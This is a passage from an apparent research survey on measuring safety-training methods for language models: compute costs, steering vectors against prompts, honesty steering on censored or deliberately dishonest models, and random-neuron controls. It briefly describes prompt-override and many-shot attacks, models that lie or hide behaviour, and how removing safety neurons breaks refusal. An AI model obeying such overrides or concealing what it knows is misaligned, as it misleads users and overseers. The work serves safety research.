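Zhao and colleagues do not state whether the two minutes include the search for safety neurons. They used 200 documents for the search after finding that small samples identified too many neurons (8,912 with 10 documents, compared with 2,329 with 200 and 2,314 with 800). The search needs only forward passes, at 2N operations per token, while training needs at most 6N, but the search covers 200 documents and the training only 50. If all the documents have the same length, the forward passes of the search take 200 × 2 = 400 units of compute and the training takes at most 50 × 6 = 300, so the search takes more compute even without counting the work of estimating each neuron's importance.

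The search matters less for NeST because the training is much longer. Searching takes one forward pass per prompt, after which fitting the classifier and grouping the neurons take comparatively little compute. Even with 20,000 prompts as long as the training examples, these passes would add only about a tenth to the compute for five epochs of training. Behrouzi and colleagues also reused the neurons and groups found in ten base models on ten fine-tuned descendants without searching again, which spreads the search's compute over several updates. However, they compare the methods' efficiency only by trainable parameters, a measure that excludes the search.

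Some studies outside safety report how much computation or time the search takes. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) estimates each neuron's contribution with many forward passes, which took about 23–24% of the total running time on two image-classification tasks. The search in CFT takes 38% as many operations as an epoch of full fine-tuning, but as much measured time as 1.8 epochs of CFT's own training. Kialy and Ben-Artzi include the search in all their totals.

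The compute needed to choose SAE features varies even more. *ESSI* (2026) counts the operations that several methods need to find the features for a concept in an image model. Its proposed method needed roughly 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron and 2,000 times fewer than CASL, though SAeUron remained the best at removing concepts. Once the features are known, steering with them may take the same amount of compute whichever method found them. Training the SAE also takes compute, which a study avoids if it uses a published one.

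### Equal budgets for tuning

Most researchers train a model many times before they get the version they report. If they try 20 settings for their own method and one for the baseline, part of any advantage may come from the extra attempts. Only one of the 64 LoRA studies that Lee and colleagues examined considered learning rate, batch size and rank together.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, show how an equal search can change results on a safety task. They trained models with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples, and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 random seeds each. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning of the encoder model scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%.

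The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, and chose each method's best rate on separate validation data. At these rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference well within the two-point margin they had set beforehand for calling the methods equivalent.

The original learning rate for LoRA was ten times that for full fine-tuning, in line with the ratio that Thinking Machines found. But both rates were four times too high for this task. On the validation data, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. Using the right ratio is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. The study tested classifiers rather than chat models that refuse requests, and it tuned only the encoder, so the effect may differ in size in a comparison like the one between NeST and LoRA.

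Methods given the same number of trials can use different amounts of compute. Six runs of LoRA at about 4ND each use about as much compute as four runs of full fine-tuning at 6ND each. But sparse methods often have more settings to tune. NeST has one threshold for selecting neurons and another for grouping them, and trying three values of each with six learning rates would take 54 runs, compared with six for full fine-tuning. A team that knows good values from earlier work can skip most of these runs, but a developer with a new kind of model may not be able to.

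Whether a method's compute should include tuning depends on the question. Kialy and Ben-Artzi count one training run at the final settings, which is the right figure for someone who can reuse those settings. *μpscaling small models* (2026) compares enlarging a trained model with training a large one from scratch. It reports compute with and without tuning, so readers can use the figure that fits their situation. Training from scratch still took about 1.4 times as much compute as enlarging after the researchers added the full search over 25 combinations of settings.

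### Comparing methods at equal compute

A complete account of a method's compute has three terms:

C = C_search + T × C_train + R × C_run

T is the number of training runs, including tuning runs; R is the number of requests the finished model answers; and C_run is the extra computation per request. A compute-matched comparison gives each method the same C and then measures safety and usefulness.

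C_run is zero for NeST and other methods that merge their update into the weights. Adding a steering vector takes a few thousand additions per token at each layer, which is negligible next to the 16 billion operations that an 8-billion-parameter model performs per token. Ablating SAE features takes more compute because the SAE has to rebuild the activation. With activations of length 4,096 and an SAE of 65,536 features, this adds about 7% to the compute per token for each layer where features are ablated.

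A longer prompt requires no training but adds computation to every request. A 200-token safety instruction adds about 3.2 × 10¹² operations per request on the same model. Five epochs of NeST on 19,000 examples of 500 tokens would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the instruction would use more compute in total after roughly 475,000 requests. If the server processes the instruction once and stores the result, the extra computation is only about 0.3% per generated token for a model with 32 layers, according to the formula for stored prompts in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026).

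Many studies equalize something other than compute, so their comparisons cannot establish that a method needs less compute. Giving two methods the same number of trainable parameters tests which makes better use of a small capacity. Training both for the same number of steps at the same batch size tests which learns more from the same examples, although a step of full fine-tuning may take 1.5 times as much compute. Matching the size of the update, for instance the length of the total change in the weights, tests which gains more from an update of a given size.

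Kialy and Ben-Artzi tested compute and capacity separately. The most efficient competing method needed 1.1 to 3.6 times as many operations as CFT to reach average accuracies between 70% and 73%. Because CFT trains far more weights than the competing methods, Kialy and Ben-Artzi then increased the share of weights trained by LoRA, SPT and GPS to a similar level and retuned their learning rates. GPS gained 3.1 points in the shortest runs, so capacity explained part of CFT's lead, but none of the three outperformed CFT.

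NeST's five epochs at about 4ND each, plus its search, used enough compute for between three and four epochs of full fine-tuning, depending on how much the search required. SN-Tune's compute, including its search, would be enough for full fine-tuning on at least 100 documents instead of 50. Neither study ran these baselines. Compute-matched studies of safety training are rare, and there seem to be none from 2025 or 2026 that compare a sparse method with full fine-tuning or LoRA for teaching a model to refuse.

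The closest work concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved some neurons and attention heads for knowledge they wanted to remove, let examples labeled as containing that knowledge update only those parts, and deleted the parts after training. They tested this on biology, using a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and plotted the results with lines of equal compute. At the same loss on other topics, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles did. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. The method calculates all gradients before zeroing some of them, which saves no compute, so localization here increased the compute needed for training.

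*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) estimates how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss as a filtered one. The researchers trained unfiltered models with different amounts of compute and fitted a curve relating compute to loss. Running full fine-tuning for different lengths of time would give a similar curve for ASR, which would show how much compute full fine-tuning needs to reach NeST's 1.1%.

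## Prompting and trained methods as rivals to steering

Steering with a difference of means, the common way to build a steering vector, needs no training, only two contrasting groups of examples and a choice of strength. This takes less compute than NeST or LoRA, but writing an instruction in the prompt takes even less. An instruction also requires no examples or access to the model's activations, and anyone can read and change it. If a steering vector makes a model no more honest than the sentence "Never lie" does, it has little practical use unless it has another advantage, such as being harder for a user to override.

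The other rival is a small fine-tune on the examples used to compute the steering vector. A team that has collected honest and dishonest answers to compute a difference of means could instead train a LoRA adapter on the honest ones, and if the adapter works better, steering was a poor use of the examples.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated requests. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE features. The tests used two layers each from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer.

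For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. The difference-of-means method used both sets, while the fine-tuning methods trained only on the answers containing the concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction from the concept's description, and the researchers put that instruction before each request.

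A judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), for following the request (i) and for fluency (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, so an answer that describes the bridge and ignores the request earns nothing.

This score depends heavily on steering strength, because a vector that is too weak changes nothing and one that is too strong ruins the answer. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five requests, chose the one that scored best, and reported its result on five other requests. They did not have to choose a strength for prompting or fine-tuning.

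| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
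| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The layer makes a difference even to prompting because each layer has its own list of concepts. LoReFT trains a low-rank edit to the activations, and the researchers counted it as fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, their own steering method, trains one direction w both to detect a concept and to produce it. During training it replaces each activation h by

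h′ = h + m w

where m is the average of the k largest values of ReLU(h · w) in the text.

Prompting had the highest average score, and ReFT-r1 was the only steering method to come near the fine-tuned models. Four other steering methods, not shown in the table, scored below the SAE features. Most of prompting's lead came from the larger model. Prompting and LoReFT scored about the same on Gemma-2-2B, but on Gemma-2-9B, which presumably follows instructions better, prompting scored about 0.36 points higher than it had on the smaller model, and LoReFT only about 0.06 higher. Full fine-tuning was tested only on the smaller model and for 20 concepts, so its average isn't comparable with the others.

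Prompting also won with less tuning. It had one machine-written instruction per concept, while each vector had 14 strengths to choose from.

### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs, and they blame the labels. They replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, give their own posts, such as "baseball". In their procedure, a feature predicts a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of the tokens in a post:

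active tokens / all tokens > τ

They scored every feature-tag pair with a version of F1, which is high only when the feature picks out most posts with the tag and few without it. They then dropped rare tags, dropped features that did poorly on a separate measure of their effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

They used these features to steer Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32. When they amplified an "alcohol" feature, for example, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking, a response that scored 1.5. On several of the forums, the average score was about as high as LoRA's in AxBench, but prompting still scored higher.

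The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on these concepts than on Neuronpedia's, possibly because tags are simpler, and LoRA might have too. LoRA was also the weaker of the two fine-tuning methods that AxBench tested on this model.

The reply also used different layers and sparser SAEs. It fixed each feature at a chosen value, whereas AxBench added the feature's direction to the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen list the choice of strength as another difference. They state that AxBench used a single value for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

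Most of these changes probably don't explain the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 randomly chosen features under their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to those in AxBench. In further tests, the sparsity of the SAE made little difference. But the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their old labels, so the improvement seems to come largely from which features they tested, not only from better labels.

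AxBench also tested the SAEs with labels, which partly addresses whether they had been given too little information. For the last row of the table, Wu and colleagues used the 144 labeled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. The average detection AUROC, the chance that an example with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

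The reply added a larger labeled collection and, more importantly, the freedom to choose the concepts. AxBench fixes a concept and then measures how well a method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the feature-concept pairs and tested the best matches, so their test excluded any concept that no feature captures well. Their result is good evidence that some SAE features steer much better than AxBench suggested. But a safety team starts with a behavior such as honesty, and can't switch to another concept, such as baseball, because it has a better feature. A matched comparison would also train LoRA and compute a difference of means for the selected tags, using the same posts.

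### Trained vectors and overridden prompts

Steering vectors have improved more through training than through selection. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a vector on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one ordinary. It trains the vector to make the answer with the concept more likely than the ordinary one when added, and to do the reverse when its direction is removed from the activations. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced PrOSV, which trains the vector's strength together with its direction and adds the vector at only a few prompt tokens.

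| Model | Prompting | RePS vector | PrOSV vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.803 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 | 0.947 | 1.102 |

Prompting no longer wins on every model, although on Qwen2.5-32B the PrOSV vector lowered accuracy on math problems more than the prompt did. The vectors were also tuned much more. Tuning RePS took 72 searches over settings on each Gemma-2 model and 168 on each Gemma-3 model. Bao and colleagues also list a score of 0.546 for SAE features on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, from work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov on selecting features that steer well. That is far above AxBench's 0.191 and not much below LoRA's 0.602, which supports the reply's finding that selection helps.

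AxBench scores are only loosely related to safety. The benchmark rewards making a concept appear in every answer, but a safe model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. An instruction can state that condition, while a fixed vector pushes every answer the same way. On the other hand, AxBench doesn't test attempts to undo the steering, and users who want harmful answers do try to override the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the conversation.

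Wu, Yu and colleagues tested suppression under attack with 20 kinds of content that a program can check for, such as a telephone number. The model was supposed to avoid the content, but the user's message told it to ignore that instruction. On Gemma-3-27B, the suppression score (out of 2) was 0.275 when the instruction to avoid the content came before the user's message, 0.135 when it came after, and 0.734 with a RePS vector. Without an attack, prompting scored higher, at 1.258 compared with 1.031, though on a different set of concepts.

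The position of the instruction mattered in a second attack, which filled the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, the vector clearly outperformed an instruction placed before these examples but only matched one placed after them. Testing only the instruction placed before the examples would have made steering look clearly better than prompting.

Bao and colleagues also found that prompting was the least robust method when users asked the model to leave the concept out. Robustness is the strongest practical argument for steering in these studies, but the first attack targeted the instruction, which a steering vector doesn't rely on. An attacker who knew about the vector would presumably try a different attack. The forbidden content was also harmless, so these scores can't substitute for attack success rates (ASR) on jailbreaks.

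### Honesty and sycophancy

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) compares the rival methods on dishonesty that comes from a developer's training. Two Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they know the facts. The test had 90 questions with ten answers each, and a judge checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

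The researchers tuned each method on ten separate questions. They tried several system prompts, and the best one differed by model. For few-shot prompting, they put 16 truthful answers on other subjects into the prompt. They fine-tuned the models on general honesty data, also unrelated to the censored topics. For steering, they computed a difference of means from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, and tuned the layer and strength.

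Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning were among the most reliable ways to make the models more truthful, but steering was not. Over ten answers, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts without any intervention and 73% after honesty fine-tuning. The methods used different examples, so the study shows which worked best as implemented, but not which would work best with the same data.

The winning methods also need controls. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversations unrelated to truthfulness made the models noticeably more honest too, as did fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general chat dataset. Much of the benefit may therefore come from disrupting the censorship rather than teaching honesty. The choice of questions probably affected the ranking as well. Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that drew false answers over questions that the models always refused, where they expect that removing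 the refusal direction would have won easily.

Fine-tuning also did well in an Anthropic study, which covered 32 deliberately dishonest models according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that honesty fine-tuning raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. This cut dishonest answers by about half, while steering cut them by only about 15%, according to *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*. That post disputes how far such results apply to steering in general.

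The post attributes steering's poor record to weak contrasting examples and badly chosen layers. Its researchers used 50 purpose-written scenarios, tested every layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. They measured honesty with MASK, which separates it from accuracy by checking whether a model lies under pressure about things it knows (*The MASK Benchmark*, 2025). Honesty rose from 53.6% to 81.2%, but the steered model's answers to ordinary requests lost to the unsteered model's in about nine of ten comparisons.

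This effect is much larger than the one in the Anthropic study, but it was measured on a different model and test. The post gives no MASK result for a rival prompt or fine-tune. An instruction to be honest would be an especially useful baseline, because the pressure to lie in MASK comes from the prompt.

On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, *Beacon* (2025) reports that steering raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 66.67% to 75.76% on 45 held-out questions. The paper's breakdown of errors implies that they fell from 15 to 11. A difference of four questions is too small to confidently rank steering against a prompt.

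### What a loss to a prompt shows

If a steering vector does worse than a prompt, the claim that the vector is effective fails, at least where the developer can write the prompt and users have no reason to resist it. We learn little from this result about how the model represents the concept. In AxBench, a linear probe detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.940, slightly better than a model prompted to detect them, yet steering along the probe's direction scored only 0.098. The activations clearly contained the information, but adding that direction was a poor way to control the answer. A prompt also works through the model's activations, so it may well succeed by changing the same representation the vector was meant to change.

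Steering can also lose because the vector is bad. The honesty post includes a test on AuditBench, where an investigating model tries to uncover behavior that another model hides. With the benchmark's original honesty vector, the investigator succeeded in 35–39% of cases, compared with 42–44% without steering. With the new vector, it succeeded in 83–91%, so the original vector's poor result did not mean that the model lacked a usable honesty direction.

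Beating a prompt doesn't establish a localization claim either, since random vectors of the same strength might have beaten it too.

Claims about what a model represents need their own tests, and can fail them without any comparison to prompting. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) had two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters answer trivia questions, then challenged the correct answers. They looked for a direction that separates the activations just before a model gives in from those just before it holds firm. In a pilot on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a difference of means seemed to find one, with an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to compute it. On held-out questions, the best AUROC in the full study was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama-3.2-1B, close to what the method produced from shuffled labels. The same procedure perfectly detected whether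 a challenge was present, so it could find a direction when one existed. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that neither model has a single usable direction for giving in at that point in the text. They leave open whether larger models have one, or whether the information is elsewhere, such as in particular attention heads.

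## Random neurons and random weights

Comparisons with full fine-tuning, LoRA or a prompt show how well a sparse method works, but not whether it works because of the neurons it selected. Testing that requires a random control, which repeats the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

If the random set does worse, the conclusion depends on how closely it resembles the chosen set. Safety neurons may be in particular layers or be unusually active, and either property could explain why changing them has a large effect. A random control rules out such an explanation only if the random neurons have the same property.

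### Four levels of matching

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used four random controls, each aimed at a different explanation. The study tests whether a representation of fear affects how cautiously the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B judges earthquake damage. Zhou first looked for neurons the model uses to recognize fear in photographs, and selected 256 of its roughly 530,000 feed-forward neurons. Setting these to zero lowered the model's accuracy on fear scenes by 0.129, or nine of the 70 test images. Zhou then drew 20 random sets for each control.

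| Control | What the random set shares with the chosen one | Rival explanation | Upper end of the 95% range for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | number of neurons | removing any 256 neurons does this | 0.014 |
| Same layers | number of neurons in each layer | removing neurons at this depth does this | 0.022 |
| Same activation size | layer, and average activation to within 10% | removing this much signal does this | 0.022 |
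| Shuffled labels | the selection procedure | the search finds influential neurons even when the labels mean nothing | 0.050 |

Activation size is only part of a neuron's influence. What a neuron adds to the residual stream is its activation multiplied by its row in W_down, so a very active neuron with a small row does little. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, rank neurons by the size of this product:

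influence of neuron i = |average activation of i| × ‖row i of W_down‖

Matching random neurons on the product would be stricter than matching them on activation alone.

For the shuffled-label control, Zhou kept the photographs, randomly reassigned their emotion labels and reran the whole search, including the step that decides how many neurons to keep. This control is important because most searches return neurons even when there is nothing to find. NeST, for example, keeps neurons whose probe weight is well above their layer's average, and some weights always are. If the weights followed a bell curve and the threshold were two standard deviations above the average, the search would return about 2.3% of the neurons in every layer even with meaningless labels.

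The shuffled-label control was also the hardest to beat. It lost up to three or four images, compared with one or two for the other controls, though a loss of nine is still far outside that range. A shuffled search may pick a different number of neurons or favor different layers, so it complements the other three controls but can't replace them.

The fear neurons passed all four controls, but removing or amplifying them barely changed the model's judgments of earthquake damage. The share of unsafe buildings it flagged changed by 0.027, or one building in 37. A random control therefore supports a localization claim only for the behavior that the researchers measured. Neurons that pass a random control on plain harmful requests may not be the ones that matter for jailbreaks.

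### How many random sets to draw

Suppose a study draws n random sets, and k of them do at least as well as the chosen set. If the chosen set were no different from a random one, it would be equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The probability of ranking as high as it did is then

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is 0.5 with one random set, 0.17 with five, 0.048 with 20 (just under the usual threshold of 0.05), and 0.01 with 99. These minimums apply only if no random set matches the chosen one. A single match among 20 raises p to 0.095.

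None of Zhou's random sets matched the fear neurons, so p was 0.048 for each of the four controls. Zhou also pooled all 80 sets and reported p = 0.012. The pooled value makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because only 20 of the 80 sets use shuffled labels and the other 60 come from easier controls.

A study that requires its neurons to pass all four controls doesn't need to correct for running four tests, since every extra test makes passing harder. A correction is needed when a study searches for several kinds of neurons and reports whichever pass. With ten candidate sets, a simple correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and each candidate then needs at least 199 random sets to reach it.

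The p-value depends only on rank, so it does not measure the size of an effect. In another test, Zhou steered the model along a fear direction and raised the share of unsafe buildings it flagged by 0.622. The best of five random directions raised it by 0.108. Despite this large gap, p was 0.167 because there were only five draws. A chosen set that beat 99 random sets by just a tenth of a point would have p = 0.01. Studies should therefore report the range of the random results along with p.

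Testing on more prompts doesn't make up for having few random sets. The variance of the ASR measured for a randomly drawn set is roughly

variance = σ²_set + σ²_prompt / m

where m is the number of test prompts, σ²_prompt measures how much results vary from prompt to prompt, and σ²_set how much they vary from one random set to another. Adding prompts shrinks the second term and leaves the first as it was. With 10,000 prompts and one random set, a researcher knows very precisely how that set behaves, and almost nothing about whether another would behave differently.

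### Removing safety neurons

Zhao and colleagues deactivated the neurons found by SN-Tune's search, about 0.5% of all neurons, in three models that were already safe, and compared the result with deactivating an equal number of random neurons. The harmful score in this test is the average ASR on three sets of harmful requests, and the ability score is the average accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K.

| Model | Measure | Untouched | Random neurons removed | Safety neurons removed |
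|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | harmful score | 4.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 |
| | ability score | 36.5 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | harmful score | 19.0 | 21.9 | 82.8 |
| | ability score | 70.6 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | harmful score | 36.7 | 38.6 | 86.5 |
| | ability score | 51.4 | 51.5 | 50.3 |

The table gives one figure per model for random neurons, without a range. If each comes from a single draw, the lowest possible p is 0.5 for one model and 0.5³ = 0.125 for all three together. These p-values greatly understate the evidence. Removing random neurons raised the harmful score by two or three points, while removing the safety neurons raised it by 50 to 83, so another random set is extremely unlikely to close the gap.

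However, the control matches only the number of neurons. SN-Tune's search selects neurons by how much their removal changes a layer's output, so the selected neurons are influential by definition, and most random neurons aren't. The ability scores partly address this objection. If the search had found neurons that the model needs for everything, removing them should also have ruined its mathematics and general knowledge, but it lowered ability by less than two points more than removing random neurons did.

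The same search, run on Wikipedia text, had already found neurons that are influential but have no special connection to harmful requests. Removing an equal number of those would have been a stricter control, because it would have tested whether removing influential neurons is enough to break safety.

Even a perfectly matched control would show only that the chosen set is unusual, not that safety depends on it alone. A random 0.5% of neurons contains, on average, 0.5% of any other critical group, and Zhao and colleagues found that safety collapsed suddenly once enough of the safety neurons were removed. Random draws would therefore almost never disable a second critical group, even if the model had several.

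### Copying activations from a safer model

The safety neurons found by Chen and colleagues also outperformed random neurons. Patching about 20,000 safety neurons with their activations from the safety-trained model at every token restored over 90% of that model's safety performance, while patching layer-matched random neurons had no effect. The researchers measured safety with a cost model, which is trained to give safer answers lower scores.

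The 90% figure appears to be a ratio of final scores, not of improvements. On one test set, Gemma-7B scored −8.2 before patching and −12.6 after it, while the safety-trained version scored −13.6. The patched score is 93% of the safety-trained score, but patching closed only 81% of the gap. This is still a large effect from patching 2.9% of Gemma's neurons.

Chen and colleagues ran t-tests on the cost scores to show that the difference from random neurons was not due to chance, and obtained p-values between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸. Values that small require many observations, so the tests presumably treated each of the 200 test prompts as a separate observation. The p-values are strong evidence that the two sets of neurons produced different answers, but they don't account for variation between random sets. Chen and colleagues mention five random draws when describing a different experiment.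 If the patching test also used five, the lowest p-value the ranking formula could give is 0.17.

A more serious problem is that the random patches were smaller. The search ranks neurons by a change score, the typical difference between a neuron's activations in the two models:

change score = √(average of (a_safe − a_unsafe)²)

Patching the neurons with the highest change scores copies over the largest activation differences. Most neurons hardly changed during safety training. In Llama-2-7B, only 876 had a change score above 0.1, and the lowest score among the 20,000 safety neurons was about 0.035. Replacing the activation of a neuron that barely changed has almost no effect, whether or not the neuron is related to safety.

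Chen and colleagues also patched blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, and found that the effect faded quickly. This is consistent with neurons with high change scores controlling safety, but also with the effect depending on how much change the patch copies over, since each block copies less than the one before. Patching a random set of neurons large enough to have the same total squared change as the safety neurons would help distinguish these explanations. If it restored safety equally well, the particular neurons would matter less than the total change.

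The training method also limits what the result can show about location. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which multiplies activations by learned factors, and applied it only to the feed-forward network. Attention had no trainable weights, so what the models learned about safety had to be stored in the feed-forward network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect the safety neurons.

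### Predicting harmful answers

The same neurons did less well against random ones in a different task. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations at the last token of a prompt to predict whether Llama-2-7B would give a harmful answer. They used one collection of prompts for training and four others for testing. The figures for random neurons are averages over five draws, matched by layer.

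| Neurons used | JailbreakLLMs | HarmBench | HH-Harmless | RedTeam | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 safety neurons | 78.2% | 76.0% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| 150 random neurons | 74.4% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| 1,500 safety neurons | 80.5% | 72.5% | 82.8% | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| 1,500 random neurons | 80.8% | 69.1% | 83.4% | 82.2% | 78.8% |

With 150 neurons, the safety neurons had a clear advantage over random neurons on two of the four test sets. With 1,500, random neurons were slightly better on three, and the safety neurons kept a higher average only because of HarmBench. The paper reports averages for the random neurons, not the individual draws, so we can't calculate p for either comparison.

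A classifier can read harmfulness from almost any random set of 1,500 neurons, about 0.4% of the model's total, so information about whether an answer will be harmful seems to be spread widely. A classifier's success on a set of this size is often used to argue for localization, but it doesn't show that those neurons are responsible for safety. The patching result is consistent with this, because a neuron can carry information that the model makes little use of.

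Chen and colleagues included a second random control that drew neurons only from the last layer. They reasoned that these neurons might be a strong baseline because they affect the output most directly. The control's average accuracy was 75.4% with 150 neurons and 78.5% with 1,500, close to that of the other random neurons.

### Whether repeated searches find the same neurons

If particular neurons are responsible for safety, a search should find largely the same ones each time. Researchers often report how much two sets overlap, and these figures need a random baseline too. Two random sets of K neurons from a pool of N share, on average,

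expected overlap = K² / N

neurons, or a fraction K/N of each set. Chen and colleagues repeated their training with five random seeds and found overlaps above 95%. Since 20,000 neurons are 5.7% of Llama-2-7B's total, chance alone would give about 5.7%, so this is a very stable result.

An overlap between sets of neurons can also look small and still be far above chance. Zhao and colleagues found that the safety neurons for different languages typically overlap by less than 30%, and concluded that each language has its own safety neurons. But two random sets, each containing 0.5% of the neurons, would share only about 0.5% of their members, so an overlap near 30% would be about 60 times the chance level. Part of that excess may arise because the search favors certain layers, and a layer-matched baseline would show how much. Shi and colleagues, who start from the top 3% of neurons in each layer,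 found overlaps of 30–60% between languages and read them as evidence of partly shared safety structures.

Agreement across training seeds doesn't guarantee agreement across data or methods. Zhou ranked neurons by four reasonable measures of sensitivity to emotion, and any two of the resulting sets shared at most 3% of their combined neurons. Combining the four rankings gave a more stable result, but searches on different parts of the data still agreed on only about 86 of the 256 fear neurons. A set that passes every random control may therefore be one of several that would have passed.

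*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines this problem for safety by running four published search methods, including SN-Tune's, on varying numbers of datasets to see whether the regions they find converge. Some of the original studies had used a single dataset, and another had sampled several times without checking whether the results agreed.

### Why removal doesn't show what to train

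Removing a neuron tests whether the model currently depends on it, while training a neuron tests whether changing it can produce a new behavior. A neuron can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a model may rely on certain neurons to refuse plain requests but learn to resist jailbreaks through different ones. The removal test is hardly possible on a base model, which already answers almost every harmful request and so can't get much worse.

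Shi and colleagues prove a result about masked training that helps to explain why random neurons are a stronger rival in training than in removal, although they offer it in support of choosing neurons carefully. Let g be the gradient of the safety loss and Pg the part of it that remains after the mask has blocked the other weights. For a small enough step size η, one step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least

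(η/2) ‖Pg‖² ≥ (η/2) κ² ‖g‖²

where κ is a lower bound on the share of the gradient's length that survives the mask. The proof doesn't use the fact that the selected neurons are safety neurons. It holds for any mask, including a random one. If a random mask keeps a fraction f of the weights, then ‖Pg‖² is on average f‖g‖², so κ² is about f.

Training random neurons should therefore still lower the loss, but more slowly. Suppose the chosen neurons make up 3% of the weights and account for 12% of the squared gradient. At the same step size, training them initially lowers the loss about four times as fast as training a random 3%. A step size four times larger might let the random neurons match that rate, at least in plain gradient descent. The relation is less exact with the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's step.

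*Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) trained a randomly chosen 0.1% of a model's weights on ordinary language tasks and matched the performance of LoRA. This required a much higher learning rate than usual. The paper shows that masking flattens the loss surface, which makes larger steps both safe and necessary. Random masking is therefore a serious competitor for any sparse training method. The result also means that a random control trained at the learning rate used for the chosen neurons may be undertuned, like the LoRA baselines that reused the learning rate from full fine-tuning.

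### Training random neurons for safety

Shi and colleagues ran both the removal test and the training test on the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They wanted vision-language models to refuse harmful requests in ten languages, whether the harmful content was mainly in the image or mainly in the text. They selected the 3% of feed-forward neurons in each layer that were most influential on harmful inputs, then dropped those that were also among the most influential on harmless inputs. They then trained LoRA with a mask that let only the remaining neurons' rows change. The random baseline used an equal number of neurons, matched by layer.

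| Condition | ASR, harm in image | ASR, harm in text |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 30.71% | 19.57% |
| Random neurons removed | 26.11% | 20.74% |
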